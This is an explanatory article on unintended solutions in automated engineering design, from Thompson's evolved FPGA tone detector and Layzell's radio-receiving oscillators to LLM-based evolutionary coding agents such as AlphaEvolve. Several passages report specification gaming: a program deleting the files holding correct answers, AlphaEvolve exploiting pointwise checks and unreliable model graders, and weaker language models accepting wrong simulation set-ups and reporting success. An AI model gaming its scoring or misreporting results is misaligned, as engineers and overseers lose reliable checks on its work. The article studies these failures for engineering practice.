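# Unintended solutions in automated engineering design: the evidence from evolved circuits to AI design agents

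## What automated design is and how it produces unintended solutions

In automated design, a program generates many candidate designs, scores each one and builds on those that score best. Engineers have used it on circuits, antennas, structural parts, lenses and software. Much of the work since the 1990s relies on evolutionary algorithms, which vary the candidates at random and keep the better ones. A person still decides what the program should look for and expresses this as a scoring function, the measurement or piece of software that gives each candidate a number (also called a fitness function, objective or reward). The person does not prescribe how to reach a high score, and the program sometimes produces unintended solutions, which are designs that reach one in a way nobody foresaw.

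### The design loop

Suppose an engineer wants a bracket that bolts to a wall and carries a pump, and wants it as light as possible.

She first needs an encoding, a way of writing down a bracket so that a computer can alter it. The encoding can be a list of numbers, such as the thickness of each wall and the position and width of each hole. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (Starostina, Hermann and colleagues, 2026) used about 1,650 values to describe a stent, the small mesh tube that holds an artery open, from its overall proportions down to bumps on the edges of single bends. The encoding can also be a program that draws the shape when it runs. *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026) encoded arrangements of solar panels this way. The search can find only designs that the encoding can express, so if the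 encoding consists of six wall thicknesses, the search can never add a second arm to the bracket.

Next comes variation. A classical evolutionary algorithm copies a bracket, nudges a few of its numbers at random and perhaps splices in some numbers from another bracket. Many of these changes make the bracket worse, which does little harm, because the program then scores every variant. For the bracket the scoring function could be as short as this:

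score = −mass, if the arm sags by at most 0.5 mm under a load of 200 newtons; otherwise reject.

The program selects the best-scoring candidates as parents of the next round and repeats the cycle until the score stops rising or the budget runs out. Many programs also keep a few odd, lower-scoring candidates so that the search does not narrow to one idea too early. The engineer knows many things about brackets that the score does not include, such as what they cost and whether a spanner can reach the bolts, and these do not affect which bracket the program selects.

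In the newer systems, a large language model proposes the variations by rewriting code. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe one such system at Google DeepMind. The system draws a parent program from a database, along with some other programs to serve as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. The model outputs an edit, which consists of a passage of the old code and its replacement. The system applies the edit, runs the user's scoring function on the result, and stores the new program and its scores in the database for later rounds. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, call any system of this type an evolutionary coding agent.

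The edits follow the logic of the parent program and any advice from the user. They are "not random character flips", as Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) put it in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. This can save many trials. In the stent study, the language model was given the strain in every bend of every stent it had proposed, and within 15 simulations it lowered the strain measure that served as the objective by 32%. An industrial shape optimiser with the same budget improved the measure by about a tenth and then stalled. But language models do not produce good ideas steadily. Across 121 recorded runs, Pelleriti and colleagues found that the models most often retuned constants, and that about 30% of the lines they added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the run.

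In the 1990s Adrian Thompson evolved a tone detector on a physical chip, and in 2006 NASA flew an evolved antenna on a spacecraft. FunSearch, an early system that used a language model in its search, appeared in 2023. It evolved a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines and needed millions of samples from the model. In 2025, AlphaEvolve evolved whole files of up to several hundred lines with only thousands of samples. Open-source systems such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve followed, and by November 2026 a language model was editing the CAD files of a medical implant.

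### Scoring in simulation and on real hardware

An engineer can find out how far a bracket sags by computing it, or by making the bracket and hanging a weight on it. The main reason to compute it is speed. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center uses commercial software to evolve designs for spacecraft brackets. According to NASA's *Evolved Structures* (2023), evolving a design takes about an hour, and making the part takes between a day and three weeks. Even at one day per part, a search that made a thousand brackets one after another would take nearly three years.

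Simulators are never perfectly accurate. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of researchers' first-hand stories, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) point out that selection sometimes turns small flaws in simulated physics, harmless in ordinary use, into the whole basis of a design. Engineers call the difference between a design's simulated and physical performance the reality gap. A more detailed simulator can narrow the gap but takes longer to run. The stent simulation inside the loop took about two hours and covered only the stent's expansion. Starostina and colleagues then checked one design in an independent model that also covered crimping and damage, which took 17 to 39 hours a run. The design was 25% better than the original by the loop's own measure and 14% less strained in the detailed model. Because the two figures cover different stages of a stent's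 life, the difference between them is not a clean measure of simulator error, but both models showed an improvement. Other projects score candidates with a surrogate model, a fast learned predictor that replaces the simulation and adds its own errors.

In intrinsic evolution, the program tests every candidate on real hardware instead of in a simulator. This is practical for a chip that a computer can rewire quickly, but much less so for machined aluminium. Physical testing avoids errors caused by an inaccurate simulator, but each test uses a particular specimen in a particular place, and the search can produce a design that depends on those conditions. If every bracket is tested on the same wall, for example, the search might settle on one that works only on that wall.

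### Four sources of unintended solutions

A solution is unintended if its makers did not foresee how it would score well. This depends partly on the makers' experience, since a veteran may have half expected a shape that astonishes a newcomer. An unintended solution is not necessarily faulty, as a bracket can surprise everyone simply by being very good. When the high score results from a fault, the fault lies in one or more of four places.

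The first is a wrong objective, where the scoring function rewards something other than what the makers want. The engineer's code specifies one load, straight down. Suppose the winning design is a thin blade standing on edge. It resists a downward pull very well for its weight, so it carries the pump as computed, but it bends the first time somebody leans on the pump from the side. The simulation was correct, but the engineer had left sideways loads out of the objective. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm with the same problem. Its makers wanted it to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead, which also raised that face. At Goddard, according to NASA's *Generative Design*, the designer marks the surfaces where a part must join its neighbours,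 the path of any laser beam, and on more complex builds the space that technicians' hands will need. The software has no other way of getting these parts of the objective.

With a wrong model, the scoring function measures the right thing, but the simulator or learned predictor wrongly predicts how the design would behave. Structural simulators divide a part into small blocks and calculate how the blocks deform together. With some simple types of block, the simulator calculates that a wall only one block thick is far stiffer in bending than the real metal would be. A search that thins the walls to one block therefore produces a design that is stiff only in simulation. The arm sags 0.4 mm in the simulator but 3 mm once machined. Ryan McClelland, who introduced these methods at Goddard, says of the software there that "left to itself, the algorithm can sometimes make structures too thin".

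Now suppose the engineer stops using a simulator, leaves the choice of material open, prints every candidate and hangs a real weight on it. The winning bracket is made of a light plastic. The measurement is accurate, and the bracket holds the weight at 20 °C for the minute that the test lasts, but it softens beside a running pump at 70 °C. This is the case of narrow test conditions, in which a design works when tested but depends on circumstances that will not hold in use. A design's operating envelope is the range of temperatures, voltages, parts and surroundings in which it must work, and the workshop test covered only a single point in it. Evolved software can fail in a similar way. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored evolved competition programs on private test cases, two of the four systems they studied had overfitted to the public cases on at least 30% of their problems.

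Tampering with the evaluator means that a candidate program changes or reads the machinery that scores it. A list of wall thicknesses cannot do this, but a script that draws a bracket can if it runs where the scoring files are. For example, a script could overwrite the table of material properties and set the density of aluminium to zero. Every aluminium bracket would then weigh nothing, and every one that was stiff enough would get the best possible score, no matter who or what drew it. Lehman and colleagues report a very similar real case. In an experiment on evolving software, one candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers. With nothing to compare against, the test gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others. The case predates language models that write code, and it required only random variation and a poorly designed test.

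These categories can overlap. The plastic bracket is a case of narrow test conditions if the engineer tested it in a cool workshop, and of a wrong model if she simulated it with a stiffness that ignores temperature. Either way, it is arguably also a case of a wrong objective, because her scoring function did not include heat. Lehman and colleagues themselves classify the deleted answers under badly specified fitness functions. In a mathematical example from Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve exploited checks that tested a condition on a whole function, such as being positive everywhere, only at separate points. That could be called a wrong objective or a wrong model of the function. Choosing the category matters less than choosing the repair, which for the bracket might be a new line in the scoring function, a better material law or a heater in the workshop.

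### Discoveries, useless tricks and hazards

An unintended solution may be what an engineer hopes for. *Evolved Structures* (McClelland, 2024) compares human and automated designs for a bracket on EXCITE, a telescope project. An expert designer and an expert analyst spent two days on theirs. The software took about an hour, and its brackets were stiffer, stronger and easier to make. Nobody at Goddard would have drawn the evolved parts made there, which McClelland describes as looking "somewhat alien and weird".

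The zero-density bracket is useless, but it only wastes a run, because anyone who sees a mass of zero knows that something has broken. The thin-walled bracket and the plastic one are hazards because they look like good brackets, and someone may well install them.

Selection acts only on the score, so a given score has the same effect whether it comes from a clever truss or a fault in the mesh. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the earlier collection of anecdotes, makes the same point for machine learning in general, where one optimisation process produces both breakthroughs and exploits. AlphaEvolve can have a language model grade qualities that are hard to put into code, such as simplicity. The model can draw on what it has read about how people use a design such as a pump, but its grade is still one more score for selection to act on. Georgiev and colleagues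 list unreliable answers from cheap language models among the loopholes that AlphaEvolve exploited in their experiments.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Researchers in the field call bad unintended solutions specification gaming or reward hacking. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The term "unintended solution" is broader because it also covers good surprises. Krakovna and colleagues place both kinds on one spectrum, with the flipped block at one end and a celebrated move by the Go program AlphaGo at the other, and concede that they have no objective way to tell them apart.

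### Verification and validation

Engineers had terms for this problem long before programs began designing parts. NASA's *Systems Engineering Handbook* distinguishes verification, which proves that a product meets each "shall" statement in its written requirements, from validation, which shows that the product does its intended job in its intended environment.

The requirements for the pump bracket might be that it weigh less than 300 grams and that its arm sag by no more than 0.5 mm under 200 newtons. NASA accepts four methods of verification: analysis (which includes simulation), inspection, demonstration and test. The choice of method matters because the thin-walled bracket passes the sag requirement by analysis but fails it by test. The zero-density bracket fails when someone weighs it. The plastic bracket passes at room temperature. It fails in what NASA calls qualification, where engineers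 repeat part of the verification at the extremes of the expected environment, but only if someone has recorded that the pump runs hot.

The blade on edge passes every check because it is light and stiff under the stated load, and no requirement covers a push from the side. Only validation can catch this weakness, by bolting the bracket to a real wall, mounting a real pump on it and having the maintenance crew work around it for a week.

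A scoring function in effect verifies every candidate, so running the same test again on the winner adds very little. Someone outside the design loop still has to validate the problem itself, by checking whether the load, material data and limits describe the job. Starostina and colleagues left the set-up of their simulations to a person because weaker language models accepted wrong set-ups and reported success.

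## The tone-detecting circuit evolved on a single chip

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex reported the first circuit evolved directly on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of many small logic cells. A string of bits loaded into the chip's memory sets what each cell does and how the cells connect. Thompson's program loaded each candidate circuit onto a real chip and measured its output. The resulting circuit distinguishes a low tone from a high one using 32 cells and no clock, and it relies on physical effects that digital designers ordinarily ignore.

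### The task and the score

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson confined the search to a 10 by 10 corner of a Xilinx XC6216, a chip with 64 rows of 64 cells. Each cell can compute any logical function of two inputs, such as AND or OR, and takes its inputs from its four neighbours. On each side it sends out either its own result or a signal that arrived on another side, so it can compute and relay signals at the same time. Eighteen bits configure each cell, so the corner takes 1,800 bits and has about 10⁵⁴² possible configurations. None of them can damage the chip, because its wiring never joins two outputs, so the search could try any string of bits without checking it first.

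The circuit had one input and one output, at fixed places. Thompson fed in square waves, which jump back and forth between two voltages, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz. The output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the wave against a clock or filter it with a resistor and a capacitor, either of which makes the task trivial, but Thompson supplied neither a clock nor these components. A signal crosses one cell in a few nanoseconds, while the two waves repeat every 1 ms and every 0.1 ms. The circuit therefore had to tell apart intervals many thousands of times longer than the delay of any of its parts, which many people thought impossible.

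The search began with 50 random strings. After testing all of them, the program copied the best one unchanged into the next generation and bred the other 49 from parents picked by rank, so that the top string produced on average twice as many offspring as the middle one. It spliced pairs of parents with a probability of 0.7 and flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new string.

A test took about five seconds. The program reset the chip, which cleared any state left over from the previous candidate, and loaded the new bits. A tone generator then played ten half-second tones, five at each frequency, in a random order that changed every time and with no gaps. During each tone an analogue integrator, a small circuit that adds up a voltage over time, recorded the output. Its reading at the end of a tone is in effect the average output voltage over that half second. The program calculated the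 score as follows:

score = (1/10) × | k₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |

where k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973.

A circuit scored higher the more its average output differed between the two tones. The score used the absolute difference, so either tone could produce the high output.

Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₂ so that a circuit could not score by simply copying its input to its output. A copied wave is high half the time under either tone, so the two averages should match and the score should be zero. In practice, the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, and the constants imply that a copied 1 kHz wave read about 0.7% higher than a copied 10 kHz wave. With both constants set to 1, this error rewarded every copying circuit, and Thompson found that the search got stuck on these circuits because no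 small change to them scored better. He then measured the error and set the constants to cancel it.

This objective was wrong because it rewarded a quirk of the measuring instrument. The error did no lasting harm, since a piece of wire is obviously not a tone detector. An earlier scoring method had failed because it registered only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a logical 1 from a 0, so it gave no credit for the very small improvements that the search needed to build on.

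### Five thousand generations

The best of the 50 random circuits held its output at 5 volts regardless of the input, and noise alone put its score slightly above zero. By generation 220, the best circuit more or less copied its input, but it added a ripple to the high part of the wave. The ripple was too fast for the chip's logic to follow, and it pulled the voltage there slightly below its normal level. Closing the loophole had removed the reward for copying but still allowed copying circuits into the search, so a variant with slight sensitivity to frequency could outscore the others.

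By generation 650 the output stayed high most of the time for the 1 kHz tone but still copied the 10 kHz tone, and by generation 1,100 the response to the 1 kHz tone was almost perfect. The best circuits in later generations lost this behaviour. At generation 1,400 the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, and Thompson thought a digital designer would find the waveforms absurd. Sometime before generation 2,800 the high and low outputs swapped tones, which the scoring allowed. The last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100, and Thompson saw no change in about another thousand generations.

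The waveforms looked absurd because the cells were not working as logic gates. A logic gate is a group of transistors with very high amplification, so its output voltage usually goes to one extreme or the other. Digital designers follow rules that give it time to get there. The main rule is that a signal may loop back to an earlier point in the circuit only at set moments, usually the ticks of a clock. These rules let designers ignore voltages and think in ones and zeros. Thompson imposed no such rules, and selection acted on whatever the transistors did.

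Evaluating 50 circuits in each of 5,000 generations required 250,000 tests. At five seconds each, the tests took up most of the run's two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on another project.

### Working cells with no connection to the output

Thompson next tried to find out which of the 100 cells mattered. He traced every path of wires that could lead to the output, which ruled out about half of them. He also ran a program that picked a cell at random, clamped its output to a constant 0 or 1, and measured the circuit's performance over a longer period than in the evolutionary run. The program left the clamp in place if performance did not drop, then moved on to another cell. In this way it built up the largest set of cells that the circuit could do without. The method worked poorly in the top left corner, where clamping any one cell did too little harm for the test to detect,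 but clamping all of them did noticeable harm. Thompson judged those cells by eye, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time.

This left 32 cells. Some had no path to the output, but clamping them still made the circuit worse. Clamping those in the top left corner caused only some unwanted pulses or a short delay before the output switched when the tone changed. Two active signals passed through another cell further down on their way elsewhere, but no neighbour received the result of that cell's own function. Clamping that function still degraded the circuit severely. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced the ones next to them through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. A circuit diagram normally shows neither, so anyone simplifying this design on paper would have deleted cells that it needed.

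### Other frequencies, temperatures and places

The score had covered two frequencies, in one laboratory, on one patch of silicon. Thompson varied each of these in turn.

The circuit also worked well at other frequencies. With the chip's case at 31.2 °C, within five degrees of its temperature during evolution, the output was steady at 5 volts for every input above 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts for every input below 1.6 kHz. Between these limits it pulsed between the two levels, spending more time at 5 volts as the frequency rose. Both of the original tones were well outside this intermediate range.

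Thompson heated the chip by putting a 60-watt light bulb next to it, and cooled it by opening all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. At 43.0 °C the output for the 10 kHz tone was no longer steady and dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. At 23.5 °C the output for the 1 kHz tone was also unsteady, with brief pulses up to 5 volts. The circuit still worked in a sense at both temperatures, but the boundary between "low" and "high" tones had shifted. It shifted because the circuit had no clock and depended for its timing on the natural behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature. Thompson thought perfect operation over the ten degrees of the evolutionary run was as much as one could reasonably expect. For engineering use, those test conditions were narrow, since a working day in an unheated room could take the circuit outside its range.

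Thompson then loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been best lost about 7% of its score, but another circuit in the population scored within 0.1% of perfect there. After 100 more generations, the search had recovered perfect performance. When Thompson moved this new population back to the original region, the best circuit again did worse, but another in the population worked perfectly.

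The original circuit also performed worse on a second, nominally identical XC6216, though without the outright failure that popular retellings often describe. In their survey *Evolving Hardware*, Gordon and Bentley say the design is not portable even to another area of the same chip, which is a harsh description of a 7% loss. They add that Masner and colleagues obtained similar results.

### How the circuit measures a pulse

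Thompson and Paul Layzell spent months working out how the circuit told the tones apart, and published their analysis in 1999. They found that it responds to the length of each individual pulse, the half of each cycle when the square wave is high. After one short pulse the output goes high, and it stays high until a single long pulse brings it down. The output changes only when a pulse ends, and it settles within 200 nanoseconds. The length of the low stretches makes no difference. The score had not required any of this, since the shortest tone in any test lasted half a second.

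The published analysis gives the two pulse widths as 500 ms and 50 ms, but "ms" must be a misprint for "µs". A 1 kHz wave repeats every millisecond and is high for half that time, or 500 µs, and a 10 kHz wave is high for 50 µs.

It was hard to find anything in the circuit that could measure such a pulse. The circuit contains loops of cells, and the number of laps a signal made round a loop would indicate the time. Thompson and Layzell divided the circuit into three parts, A, B and C, according to how these loops were arranged. A high input breaks every loop in A and B, just as a 0 on one input of an AND gate makes its output 0 whatever the other input is. Within 20 nanoseconds of the start of a pulse, all the gates in A and B have settled at fixed values. Part C, which contains the output, has its own loop that could in principle oscillate, but the output showed no activity during a pulse.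 The circuit therefore appears to do nothing for almost all of the 50 or 500 microseconds, yet its output is correct 200 nanoseconds after the pulse ends.

Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and checked it in several ways:

- They measured the chip's power consumption, which returned to its resting level during a pulse.
- They brought internal signals out to a pin one at a time. This sometimes upset the circuit, but they managed to observe at least one signal from every loop while the circuit was still working, and saw no activity.
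- They built a detector out of two spare cells to catch pulses too brief to show up at a pin. It caught none in any loop.
- They simulated the circuit in software, trying many different time delays and stray capacitances. The simulated circuit never distinguished the tones.
- They rebuilt it from separate chips, using the same type of switch from which the FPGA makes its gates and imitating the relative delays. The copy did not work either.

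Thompson and Layzell found another clue in the circuit's first ancestor that responded to frequency at all. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower rate. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams. The mutations between them had changed only details such as where a cell picked up an input that it did not use.

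They concluded that the length of a pulse leaves some physical trace in part A. When the pulse ends and the loops are free to run again, A starts to oscillate in one of two ways depending on that trace, and B and C turn the difference into a steady output within the first 100 nanoseconds. The researchers understood this last step well enough to reproduce it in simulation. It also explains why the unconnected cells matter, since they all lie on or beside the wires from A to B and C. The exact delays on those wires are crucial, and changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells.

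Thompson and Layzell could not explain the trace. They ruled out circulating signals, heat from the circuit's own activity, and gates at levels between 0 and 1 as causes. They guessed that a stray capacitance somewhere on the chip slowly charged or discharged during the pulse.

The analysis helps engineers decide whether to use such a circuit. A circuit full of loops might run correctly for hours and then switch to some other behaviour, which a five-second test would not reveal. Thompson and Layzell considered such a failure highly unlikely here, because every high half of the input wave forces the gates back to the same state. This is a good argument about the circuit's logic, but it is less reassuring about the timing, which depends on an unidentified effect that survives the reset. Until someone identifies that effect, engineers cannot predict how the timing will change as the chip ages.

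Thompson's circuit failed in simulation but worked on the chip, so an engineer who relied on the simulator to verify it would have rejected a working circuit. The thin-walled bracket in the previous section showed the opposite error, passing in simulation and failing in metal.

### Evolving on several chips at once

Thompson proposed testing every candidate circuit on about ten nominally identical FPGAs from different production batches, held at different temperatures with electric heat pumps and run at a range of supply voltages. Each candidate would be scored on how well it worked across the whole set, so a circuit that relied on a peculiarity of one chip would do badly on the other nine. Because the chips could run side by side, the search would take no longer. Thompson did not promise success, since no set of ten chips covers every combination of conditions, but he thought the tests could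 be set up to make a general solution easier to evolve than a specialised one.

He tried the idea with five chips in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998). According to Gordon and Bentley, he first drew up an operating envelope covering temperature, power supply, differences in manufacture and packaging, nearby electronics, the load on the output, and position on the chip. He then took the final population from the tone experiment and continued evolving it on five FPGAs kept at the limits of this envelope. A degree of robustness evolved in four out of five cases. Gordon and Bentley don't make clear whether a case is a chip or a separate run, so the result is better treated as evidence that the method can work than as a success rate.

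In *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, Thompson and Layzell (2000) again tested candidates across an operating envelope, but this time they also supplied a 6 MHz clock signal, which a circuit could use or ignore. The evolved circuit used the clock, and it behaved exactly the same in a digital simulator as on the chip. The 1996 circuit had never worked in simulation. The new circuit's behaviour could therefore be explained in ones and zeros, without any unknown capacitance, although nothing in the set-up had required a digital design. The simulated signals were also full of brief transients, and Thompson suggested that evolution might find designs that human methods would miss but that are still properly digital, with the robustness this brings.

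It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the varied conditions and how much from the clock. A circuit with a clock does not need to rely on physical quirks of the silicon to measure time, so it might have come out digital even on a single chip. But the 1998 experiment had already produced some robustness from varied conditions alone. Neither change stopped the search from trying unconventional circuits, as restricting it to conventional designs from the start would have.

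Researchers working on space electronics have considered a different approach, in which hardware evolves again whenever its surroundings change. NASA Tech Briefs (2004) describes circuits that would redesign and reconfigure themselves during missions where temperatures may fall below −220 °C or exceed 470 °C. Gordon and Bentley summarise a test in which Stoica and colleagues exposed multipliers, logic gates and other circuits, some evolved and some conventionally designed, to extreme temperatures. Further evolution at the extreme temperature could restore all of them. But after 200 generations there, populations of 50 circuits often did worse under standard conditions, where they had once worked perfectly. A population can therefore lose robustness it once had, because selection preserves the ability to work at normal temperatures only while the circuits are tested at them.

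In later work on gates made from individual transistors, the same group tested each candidate at different frequencies and with different loads. It spread the tests of temperature, voltage and manufacturing variation across the population, so that each candidate faced only some of them. This saved time, but only some of the finished circuits passed when the researchers gave them the full set of tests. Every circuit that went through the full range of validation worked when made as a custom chip.

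### One run, and the modern repeats

Thompson's 1996 paper reports a single successful run, and the widely discussed circuit is the best individual of that run's last generation. This one example is enough to show that an unclocked patch of 100 cells can separate these two tones, which many people had doubted. Together with the 1999 analysis, it also shows that a search on real hardware can use effects missing from the engineers' model of it.

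One run cannot show how often evolved circuits lose performance when moved. The 7% loss is a single measurement on one circuit, and a second run might have produced a design that moved without any loss, or one that stopped working altogether. The run also does not establish that evolution needs less silicon than human designers. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that a person would have needed significantly more, but he admitted that a genius might prove him wrong, and the paper includes no human design for comparison.

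More runs would answer such questions, but for a long time they were difficult to do. Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series soon after these experiments, and manufacturers stopped documenting what the individual bits in their configuration files did. The runs became easier after hobbyists and researchers worked out the configuration format of a cheap modern FPGA, the Lattice iCE40, and presented it at a conference in Hamburg in 2015.

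*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) repeated the tone experiment on an iCE40 and again produced a working discriminator, so the basic result does not depend on the chip family that Thompson used. Its set-up could also load over 130 times more configurations per second than earlier ones. In *Reduction of Bitstream Size for Low-Cost iCE40 FPGAs*, Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan (2022) found a way to shorten the file that the computer loads onto the chip. This saves more than 11 hours in an experiment with 250,000 reconfigurations, the number of tests in Thompson's run. These speedups make it practical to repeat a run many times and count how often the evolved circuit depends on the particular chip it evolved on.

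Evolution has also solved the tone-detecting task without an FPGA. *Evolution in Materio* reports that researchers trying to compute with the physics of a material evolved a device that distinguished 100 Hz from 5 kHz. Not all of their attempts succeeded, and a report of one good run may leave out such failures.

Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, tested directly whether a circuit evolved on one iCE40 would work on another. Their task, to produce an oscillator with a set frequency, was simpler than Thompson's. They evolved 50 circuits for 100 generations on a block of 96 cells without a clock. The score was 1/|f − n|, where f is the desired frequency and n is the number of pulses a microcontroller counted in one second, so it did not measure the spacing of the pulses. The best circuit reached the maximum score, but on an oscilloscope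 it hardly looked like an oscillator. Its output stayed high and dipped at irregular intervals, and the counter registered each return to the high level as a pulse. Over repeated measurements, the frequency missed its target by as much as 100 Hz.

When the researchers loaded this circuit into three other chips of the same model, two gave no measurable output, and the third oscillated at a very different frequency, around 30 kHz. They had also loaded a hand-made oscillator, a simple ring through all the cells, into four chips. It ran on all four, at frequencies between 9.37 and 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6%, so the chips were quite similar for a conventional design. The evolved circuit's results on the other chips were far worse than Thompson's 7%, although they too come from a single evolved circuit.

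Temperature also had a stronger effect than in 1996. When Whitley and colleagues heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output fell to zero. Normal behaviour returned once the chip cooled. After they refrigerated it to 7 °C, it produced no output for several minutes, until it warmed to nearly its usual operating temperature.

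## Evolved oscillators that depended on the laboratory around them

Thompson's tone detector was hard to analyse partly because nobody could put a probe inside the chip. His colleague Paul Layzell built a circuit board on which test equipment could reach every wire, and used it to evolve oscillators, which are circuits that produce a regular wave. Half of the runs succeeded, but some circuits scored well by amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and others stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron.

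### A board made of switches

The board is a triangular grid of about 1,500 electronic switches (Layzell, 1998, *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*). Components, which can be single transistors or whole integrated circuits, plug into it on small cards. The switches determine which pins connect to which, and they can wire the components together in every possible way. The grid has about 10⁴²⁰ settings, and a computer can load one in under a millisecond.

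A closed switch behaves like a resistor of about 50 ohms, so even a short circuit cannot burn it out if the supply voltage is low enough. The search could also use this resistance as part of a circuit. In an early trial, Layzell started from a poor NOT gate, a circuit whose output should be high when its input is low, and vice versa. Over 470 generations the gate's score tripled, although it still had the same single transistor. The search had mainly connected several switches side by side between the transistor and the 0-volt line, which lowers their combined resistance. Layzell had included the switches as wiring and had not planned this use of them, but it was sound engineering and easy to understand.

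Layzell then evolved a NOT gate from random wiring, with two transistors available. After about 2,000 generations without a useful circuit, a gate appeared, and 50 generations later it was nearly perfect. It did not use the 0-volt line, so in theory it should not have worked. Its path to 0 volts ran through the 10-megohm input of the oscilloscope he had attached to the output. The gate stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope. In simulation, the gate worked with a resistor in the oscilloscope's place, which confirmed the explanation.

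This is a case of narrow test conditions, because the gate inverted its input only with the oscilloscope attached. The oscilloscope's readings were accurate, although the case resembles tampering with the evaluator in that the instrument had become part of the circuit. The gate did not depend on its particular transistors, since Layzell got almost the same score after swapping in others. A later gate, evolved with ten transistors, worked without the oscilloscope.

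### Scoring an oscillator

An ordinary oscillator gets its timing from a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Low frequencies need large capacitors, which are hard to make on a chip, so manufacturers usually add them separately, at extra expense. Layzell wanted an oscillator that ran at exactly 25 kHz and used ten bipolar transistors, a type common in amplifiers, but no capacitors.

Logic gates connected in a loop will usually oscillate, but transistors do so only within narrow ranges of voltage and current, which random wiring rarely produces. In preliminary trials, Layzell rewarded only the frequency and amplitude (the size of the swings) of an oscillation, which gave the search nothing to start from. He therefore rewarded the amplitude of any output, even noise. A circuit that amplifies noise is a step towards an oscillator, which is an amplifier whose output feeds back into its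 input.

Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, give the resulting scoring function:

score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|), if f is above 60 Hz; otherwise score = a.

- a is the output's amplitude and f its frequency, each averaged over 20 readings taken 100 microseconds apart.
- f_target is 25,000 Hz. The last bracket is largest when f equals the target, and shrinks by one for every hertz of error in either direction.
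- f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of the 20 frequency readings. Their ratio is 1 for a perfectly steady frequency and falls towards 0 as the frequency wanders.
- k converts hertz into volts, with 25 kHz corresponding to 3 volts.

If amplitude is also measured in volts, a steady wave at the right frequency earns 3 points, while an amplitude of 100 millivolts earns only 0.1. Amplitude would then matter a lot at the start of a run and very little near the end.

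Layzell foresaw one outside signal, mains hum, and used the 60 Hz limit to keep it from scoring. Mains hum is the 50 Hz signal that British wiring induces in nearby circuits. Without the limit, a circuit that merely picked up the hum would have earned only 0.2% of the maximum for frequency, but small undeserved rewards can matter early in a search, as they did with Thompson's copying circuits.

He also guarded against aliasing, in which a computer samples a fast wave too rarely and records it as a slower one. A separate device converted the frequency to a voltage before the computer took its readings. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) reports aliasing in oscillators that researchers at Bell Labs evolved on FPGAs. The circuits came close to their target frequencies by aliasing a harmonic, a multiple of the target. The objective was wrong because the score rewarded the frequency the computer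 recorded rather than the one the circuit produced. Those oscillators were also sensitive to temperature and to the piece of silicon they ran on.

### The oscillators that worked

Ten of Layzell's 20 runs produced an oscillator with a frequency within 1% of the target and an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. According to Bird and Layzell, these were the first oscillators evolved on real hardware that reached their target frequencies.

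The two researchers struggled to work out how the circuits worked. One possibility was a beat, the slow pulsing produced when two fast oscillations differ slightly in frequency. Thompson had once evolved a simulated slow oscillator that used this effect, but an oscilloscope showed that a typical circuit of Layzell's did not. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuit failed to oscillate. They suspected that the switches played a part, since each has a little capacitance and inductance of its own. Layzell had designed the board to allow measurement, but each switch sits inside a sealed chip, and a probe can reach only its two ends.

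Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%, or 7.5 kHz for an oscillator meant to run at 25 kHz. Such differences between transistors are normal. The BC109, a common type that Layzell discusses in his 1998 report, has a typical current gain of 350, but individual specimens range from 200 to 800. Conventional designers choose circuits that need only a certain minimum gain, and Layzell estimates that an amplifier of this sort takes about four times as many external components. The search tested every candidate on the same ten transistors, so it did not favor circuits that would tolerate different ones. These oscillators met the objective, but the test conditions were again too narrow.

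### The circuits that became radios

Some other circuits scored highly but did not show stable oscillation on the oscilloscope. Their outputs were a weak 10 to 50 millivolts, and the frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory.

A radio receiver needs an aerial and a very high input impedance, so that it draws almost no current from the aerial and does not weaken the faint signal. The circuits used the copper tracks of the printed circuit board as an aerial. The tracks led to an open switch, whose impedance is at least 100 megohms. In many of the non-oscillating circuits, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close to the board and stayed high until the person moved the hand away or was earthed, which confirmed the high impedance.

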